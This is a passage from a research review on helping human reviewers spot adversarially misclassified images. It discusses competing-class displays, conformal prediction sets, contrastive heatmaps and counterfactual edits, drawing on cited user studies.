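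In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022) measured the true class's rank when an attack transfers to another model. They used a ResNet-50 to compute alterations of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 for 1,000 photographs, then showed the altered photographs to other networks. With small steps, the true class's average rank on those networks was only about 15th of 1,000 classes after 20 steps. With larger steps, it reached about 40th. The true class could still have stayed second or third on many photographs, since a few ranks in the hundreds would raise the average a lot. Even so, an attacker without access to the reviewer's model can often push the true class out of the five classes that the display would show.

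Zhang and colleagues also designed a loss that lowers the true class's rank more effectively. If J(x, k) is the ordinary loss when we treat class k as the true one, y is the real true class and K is the number of classes, the new loss is

J(x, y) − (1/K) Σ J(x, k)

The two losses change the class scores differently. Suppose an attack has already given "malamute" nearly all the probability for a picture of a husky. Raising the ordinary loss further pushes the husky score down and the malamute score up, with about equal strength. Raising the malamute score doesn't lower husky's rank, because malamute is already ahead. The new loss still pushes the husky score down at almost full strength, but spreads the upward push evenly over all 1,000 classes, so husky also falls relative to classes such as spaniel and teapot. On the attacked model itself, the new loss came close to the largest possible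 drop in rank.

An attacker who knows about the display can therefore defeat it if it relies on the model's ranking. A second weakness is that the display uses the model's internal features to pick the nearest image within each class. An attack changes those features, so even when husky is among the five classes, the chosen husky may be a poor match for the dog in the photograph.

A safer design might choose the competing classes from a fixed list of lookalikes. Whenever the model's label was "malamute", the reviewer would see a husky and an Eskimo dog, regardless of how the model ranked them for that photograph. An attacker could remove them only by changing the pixels enough to change the label. To hide the true class, the attacker would need a wrong label whose list omits it. A good list omits only classes that look different from the label, so that wrong label would be easier to reject.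 The list would work less well for groups such as terriers, which have too many similar breeds to show at once. It would also not prevent the extra false rejections in the bird study.

### Lists of alternative labels

Other researchers have given people several possible labels in words instead of pictures. The experiments below show whether knowing the alternatives improves decisions, but none used adversarial images, and in most of them people named the picture or made a choice themselves instead of judging a label.

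A simple list has a fixed length, such as the model's top three or top five labels. *Conformal prediction* produces lists of varying length that contain the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95 percent. A developer runs the model on pictures with known labels and finds a cut-off score that the true class reaches in 95 percent of them. For each new picture, the system lists every class that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off were a probability of 5 percent, a photograph scored 59 percent husky, 33 percent malamute and 8 percent Eskimo dog would get all three labels, but one scored 99 percent husky would get only that label.

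The 95 percent rate holds only if new pictures resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and attackers deliberately break this condition. If an attack makes the model give "malamute" a probability of 99 percent, the list will be short and wrong, and its shortness will suggest high confidence.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 450 people worked on three tasks with no list, a fixed-length list or a conformal list, with 50 people for each combination. People with fixed-length lists were significantly more accurate than people without lists on two of the tasks. People with conformal lists were more accurate than those with fixed-length lists on all three, with medium-sized differences. Both kinds of list contained the right answer equally often, so the advantage must come from the conformal lists being shorter on average, or from their length indicating how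 uncertain the model was.

*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reports a much larger experiment in which list length also mattered. In it, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers to multiple-choice questions about 1,200 images, with different sets of options for the same image. People were more accurate when they had fewer options, unless the image was very easy. This may be a reason to show fewer than five competing classes, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the true class, especially after an attack.

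Conformal lists don't always help people more than a model's top-ranked labels do. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), 600 people labelled images with conformal lists, top-ranked labels or no help. On images like those the model had learned from, people were less accurate with conformal lists than with top-ranked labels. On unfamiliar kinds of image, where the model's stated probabilities were less reliable, people were more accurate with conformal lists of any length. They also tended to rely too much on the model's suggestions, even when its probabilities were misleading. The result for unfamiliar images is encouraging, but it may not hold for strong attacks, which can make a model confidently wrong in a way that unfamiliar images usually don't.

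Showing people a list that contains the right answer may not make them more accurate. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022), people labelled 18 pictures from CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. One group saw the model's top label and the other saw a conformal list. The researchers deliberately included pictures where the top label was wrong but the list contained the true class. The two groups were about equally accurate, but people rated the lists as more useful on hard pictures and reported more trust in the model.

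A list of names can only help people who know what the names mean. Someone who reads "malamute, husky, Eskimo dog" learns that the model was unsure, but not how the breeds differ. Example images may show the differences, so the results for lists are a better guide to how well examples would work for everyday objects than for breeds or bird species.

### Contrasting the answer with what a person would say

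All of these aids take the alternatives from the model, but the useful comparison may be with what the person would otherwise have believed. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used a second model to predict the answer an average person would give. Their system identified how this answer differed from the AI's and used a language model to describe the difference. The task was to recommend exercise, not to classify images.

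The experiment had 628 participants in five groups. One group worked without AI, and another saw ordinary explanations that justified only the AI's choice. The other three saw contrastive explanations that compared the AI's choice with the predicted human answer, with a random alternative, or with the participant's own first answer. People who saw the contrast with the predicted human answer improved their own skill at the task more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate.

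The choice of alternative seems to have mattered, but the evidence is weak. People learned more when the alternative was the answer the system predicted they would give than when it was random, but the difference was only marginally significant. Asking people for their own answer first did not clearly improve learning or accuracy, and they felt less competent and less independent than when the system predicted their answer.

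In image review, the competing class could be the label most people would guess, rather than one chosen from the classifier's ranking. A faint alteration hardly affects people, so most would still call an attacked picture of an accordion an accordion, and the contrast "vacuum rather than accordion" would expose the error. With dog breeds, however, the average person may guess wrong. A program that predicts people's guesses from the altered picture could also be fooled, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

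The gain in skill may matter more for near misses than the lack of any gain in assisted accuracy. A reviewer who has learned how malamutes differ from huskies can use that knowledge on later photographs, even when the display leaves out the true class. But Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning and caution that it may not last.

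## Can a heatmap or an edited image show the difference between two classes?

A reviewer who sees a row of photographs from competing classes still has to work out how a malamute differs from a husky. Two kinds of explanation are meant to show the difference. A *contrastive heatmap* marks the parts of the picture that support one class over another. A *counterfactual image* is a copy of the picture, edited so that the model labels it differently, which lets the reviewer see what would have to change. Both depend on the model's own scores, which an attack has distorted.

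### Subtracting one heatmap from another

Subtracting the ordinary heatmap for one breed from the heatmap for another removes the evidence they share. In an invented example, three regions of a photograph contribute these amounts to the two scores:

| Region | Husky | Malamute | Malamute minus husky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Chest | 3.0 | 4.4 | +1.4 |
| Snow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

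The ordinary heatmaps for malamute and husky are both hottest on the face. When the husky map is subtracted from the malamute map and negative values are set to zero, only the chest is marked. Subtracting the other way marks only the face. These maps show the reviewer which regions matter, but not which features in those regions distinguish the breeds. The method works only if the model's evidence for the two breeds is in different places. If every region gave malamute 10 percent more than husky, the malamute map would keep its shape and the husky map would be blank.

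Contrastive Whole-Output Explanation, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, uses this subtraction and adds a rule for choosing which classes to compare. In one photograph of a cello and a guitar, a ResNet-50 gave cello 83.9 percent, acoustic guitar 8.1, banjo 3.6, violin 2.1 and electric guitar 0.8. The second-ranked label belongs to the other instrument, so contrasting it with "cello" would mostly show where each instrument is. The informative comparison is with violin, in fourth place. The method finds it in these steps:

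1. Before anyone uses the system, run the classifier on its training pictures and list the top labels for each.
2. Group labels that often appear in the same lists. Cello and violin form one group here, and the two guitars and the banjo form another.
3. For a new picture, divide the top labels (at most five in the experiments) into these groups.
4. Make a heatmap for each group and subtract the heatmap for all the other groups. The result shows which object the group refers to.
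5. Within that region, make a heatmap for each class and subtract the heatmap for the rest of its group.

For a class c in group C, the heat at each point in the region is

max(0, H(c) − H(C without c))

where H is an ordinary heatmap. To make one for a whole group, the program treats the group as a single class whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. In the example, the cello map marked the bottom of the body, which is much larger on a cello. The violin map marked the middle of the strings, which looks similar on both instruments.

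The groups of classes come from ordinary training pictures, so an attack on one photograph can't alter them. But the method compares only the top-ranked classes, so an attack can still keep the true class out of the comparison unless a designer contrasts the label with every class in its group.

In one natural error, ResNet-50's top five labels for a padlock were necklace, whistle, magnetic compass, stopwatch and wall clock, with the true class missing. Xie and colleagues note that the map for "wall clock" marked two keys that resemble a clock's hands. The map helps someone who already knows the object is a padlock understand the mistake, but it also gives a plausible reason for a wrong label.

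Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, multiply heatmaps instead of subtracting them:

heat = (evidence for malamute) × (highest husky evidence − husky evidence here) × (evidence for high confidence)

The product is large only where the model's evidence is strong for malamute and weak for husky. Wang and Vasconcelos added the third map, which marks regions that make the classifier confident, because the first two are too coarse to isolate a small difference between similar classes. The third map tends to be sharper.

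### Can people read a contrastive heatmap?

Xie and colleagues tested their maps on 60 postgraduates taking a machine-learning course and 60 first-year undergraduates who had never trained such a model. Each participant was shown one of three kinds of heatmap. They saw an unattacked ImageNet photograph with two heatmaps and matched each heatmap to one of two labels. The labels came from ten easily confused pairs, such as cello and violin, ambulance and police van, or folding chair and rocking chair. Participants practised with feedback, then matched heatmaps for new photographs without it.

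| Heatmaps | Postgraduates correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 45% | 40% |
| *SCOUT* | 57% | 51% |
| Two-stage contrast | 83% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so separate heatmaps were no help. The advantage of the two-stage maps is far larger than the study's margins of error, which were at most 12 percentage points. This doesn't show that grouping the classes caused the advantage, because the two contrastive methods also combine the maps differently. In automatic tests, Xie and colleagues found that subtraction without grouping already did better than the *SCOUT* formula.

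Matching heatmaps to labels is closer to the prediction task than to judging whether a label is right. Participants learned, for example, that a red cross counts towards "ambulance" and not "police van", but they didn't say whether either label was correct. The researchers told them to learn how the model behaves instead of relying on their own experience. They also excluded unfamiliar and specialised classes, so the study did not cover pairs like husky and malamute.

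### Teaching people to tell two birds apart

People can also learn the classes from contrasts before they review anything. Wang and Vasconcelos adapted a 2019 experiment in which learners classified photographs of two bird species. After a mistake, learners saw the bird beside one of the species they had wrongly chosen, with a box around a matching region in each picture. A program had found the regions by searching for a patch of the second picture that would push the classifier towards the second species if it were swapped into the first. Learners then classified birds without help. According to Wang and Vasconcelos, the boxes worked much better than only telling learners whether they were right.

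They thought that experiment was flawed because learners could use parts of the bird outside the boxes and could separate the species by colour alone. Their version used the Kentucky warbler and the hooded warbler (*Setophaga citrina*), which people can't tell apart by colour alone, and darkened everything outside the marked regions. At the start, every participant answered "don't know" for all 20 photographs. Participants then studied ten pairs of birds and classified 20 more photographs without aids.

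| Regions shown during learning | Correct afterwards | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Regions chosen by *SCOUT* | 95% | 3.3 |
| Whole pictures | 77% | 1.5 |
| Random regions | 60% | 0.5 |

The d′ values assume that people made equally many mistakes on both species. When a label can only be one of two lookalikes, naming the bird and judging the label require the same skill, so this experiment is better evidence for catching near misses than the matching study. But it covers only one pair of species, and Wang and Vasconcelos report the averages without the number of learners.

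Here the system had the correct label for every picture it explained. A reviewing system lacks these labels, but a supervisor could train reviewers on pictures with known labels and then let them work without aids. An attacker could do little to undermine what the reviewers had learned, since a faint alteration leaves a bird's markings visible. However, a collection of 200 species has 19,900 pairs, so training would have to concentrate on those that the classifier often confuses.

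*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) refines the region swap by requiring both patches to show the same body part, so a beak replaces a beak. It also reports an advantage over earlier explanations in teaching experiments with bird species.

### When the smallest edit is itself an attack

A counterfactual image has to meet two demands: the model must give it the desired label, and it must stay close to the original. The usual method looks for the image x′ that minimises

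L(f(x′), y′) + λ · R(x′, x)

where L measures how far the model's output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, R measures the size of the change, and λ sets the balance between them. This works well for a table of facts. If a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns $20,000, the result might be that it would have approved the loan at $25,000.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) point out in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that, for photographs, the same search tends to produce an adversarial example. A faint pattern over the pixels changes the label while moving the image only a very small distance, so a person learns nothing from the smallest edit.

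Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a husky so that a classifier labels it "malamute", and a reviewer asks what edit would change the label to "husky". Undoing the attacker's alteration would work, but the reviewer would then see two images that look identical, even though the invisible difference between them caused the error. Being able to change the label with an invisible edit also doesn't prove that "malamute" was wrong, because equally faint changes can overturn most correct labels.

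Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, use such an invisible edit as an intermediate step and show people only its effects inside the network. To explain why a picture is classified as an ostrich rather than a bustard, their method, counterfactual contrastive explanation, edits the picture to lower the ostrich score and raise the bustard score while keeping the other scores nearly constant. The L2 change is at most 2, which for a 224×224 colour picture is typically little more than one brightness level out of 255 per value. The method then compares the bustard heatmaps before and after the edit. One map marks where the evidence for "bustard" grew, and another marks where it shrank.

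They also applied the method to a picture of an ostrich that had been altered with projected gradient descent so that the network labelled it "bustard". Grad-CAM marked the body both before and after the attack, but the contrastive maps changed. For the attacked picture, they marked the head and body as important for "bustard" and the neck as less important. The change shows where the attack took effect in the network, but a reviewer could easily conclude that the bird's head and body look like a bustard's.

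In the human test, 100 engineering students saw ten ImageNet photographs with the model's result and three kinds of heatmap, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each heatmap convinced them of the result. The contrastive maps averaged 4.34, compared with 4.02 for Grad-CAM and 2.93 for a third method, and 92 percent of students said that the contrast increased their confidence in the model. The students never had to decide whether a label was right, and the higher rating could be a disadvantage in review, because reviewers catch fewer errors if a map makes wrong labels more convincing.

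Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, object that an imperceptible edit is an unconvincing basis for an explanation. Their method, aimed at misclassified birds and dogs, swaps pieces of the network's internal features instead:

1. Measure how much each position in the last grid of features contributes to the wrong label, by damping that position and running the rest of the network again.
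2. Replace the most influential piece with a similar one from 20 correctly classified pictures, choosing one that also raises the score of the true class.
3. Repeat until the model gives the true class, up to 100 times.
4. Compare the features before and after, and mark the regions that supported each label.

When the model labelled a cactus wren *Geococcyx* (a roadrunner), the maps marked the head as evidence for the wrong label and the feet as evidence for the right one. Zhang and colleagues report only automatic scores, such as how quickly the model's probability recovers as a program restores a blurred picture, starting with the regions the map ranks highest. The procedure also requires knowing the true class. A developer studying past errors knows it, but a reviewer who already knew it would not need an explanation.

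### Searching among realistic images

Another way to avoid invisible edits is to let the search produce only realistic pictures. Goldwasser and Hooker do this with a generative model, a network that has learned to make pictures from a short list of numbers. An encoder first converts the photograph x into such a list, z. The program then changes the list and not the pixels:

z ← z + η · ∇f(G(z))

Here G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z, f is the classifier's score for the desired class, the gradient is with respect to z, and η is the step size. The program repeats the step until the score is high enough. This is still a gradient attack, but it can change the picture only through the generator. Changing z usually alters an object's shape, because the generator has learned to draw objects rather than faint patterns.

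Goldwasser and Hooker tried this on handwritten digits, using 64 numbers to represent each image instead of its 784 pixels. In one example, a classifier had mistaken a 6 for a 0. As the search raised the score for 6, the stroke at the top left grew longer, which shows that the stroke had been too short for the classifier to label the image a 6. Other natural errors included a 7 mistaken for a 1 because its tip dipped down, and an 8 mistaken for a 1 because its base was open. They also edited photographs of faces, for instance to add or remove a smile, but did not test whether any of these images helped people.

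The result depends on how well the generator reproduces the original image. In some faces, the generator altered the eyes, hair or profile before the search began. If it reproduces a husky badly, the image might lose the details that identify the breed.

The same problem arises in *Counter-DECEIVR*, in which Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) edit fake faces until a deepfake detector accepts them as real. They require an edit to be small, visible in the regions the detector used, and realistic. Without the last two conditions, they note, it is just an adversarial attack. Their program turns the picture into noise and back, using the detector's gradient to steer the later steps and a Grad-CAM heatmap to concentrate the changes. At the settings used for comparison with other methods, the edits changed the detector's verdict in 95 to 100 percent of cases. At the strongest settings, a pair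 of glasses disappeared from one face, which they attribute to what the generator had learned about faces, not to evidence the detector had used. They evaluated the edits with automatic scores and did not test people.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue against using any generator, because it explains one opaque model with another and a very realistic edit may hide the evidence that the classifier used. Instead, they take a scan that the classifier labels healthy and find the most similar scan that it labels diseased. They then take the pixel values that were enough for the "diseased" label and gradually move a small patch of the healthy scan towards them until its label changes. The best version of this method succeeded for 85 percent of 560 brain scans within a set limit on perceptual distance, and for 67 percent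 of 277 skin images within a looser limit.

These edits do not have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a medically meaningless change that still produces a diagnosis exposes a fault in the classifier. They leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work.

### A true difference that did not cause the error

An auditor wants to know what the classifier responded to, whereas a reviewer mainly needs to know how the two classes differ. The reviewer could learn something true about malamutes from an edit that gives a dog a heavier build, even if the attacked model ignored build. The edit becomes harmful when the reviewer takes the heavier build as the reason for the model's label.

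The direction of the edit can make this worse. Suppose again that build averages 0 for huskies and 2 for malamutes, and that the model labels a dog "malamute" when its build is above 1. A husky has a build of 0.5, but an attack makes the model respond as if it were 1.5. If the attack's effect survives the editing, the search has to reduce the build below 0 before the label returns to "husky". The reviewer then sees the real dog beside a slimmer-than-average husky and may conclude that the real dog is too heavy to be a husky. The edit can therefore support the wrong label even though it shows a true difference between the breeds.

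The generator may instead remove the attacker's pattern when it first reproduces the photograph. The model would then label the copy "husky" before any edit, and there would be no difference to show. The change of label could itself be a useful warning. But a poor copy might also change a correct label, and an attacker with access to the generator could look for an alteration that survives the copying.

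Editing an ordinary training picture would be safer than editing the suspect photograph, because the attacker's pattern would not affect the edit. A program could edit a training picture of a husky until the model classified it as a malamute, then show both versions beside the suspect photograph. The reviewer could see which version the dog under review resembled more. Someone who knows the breeds would first have to check that the edit showed a real difference between them. None of these studies tested such a display.
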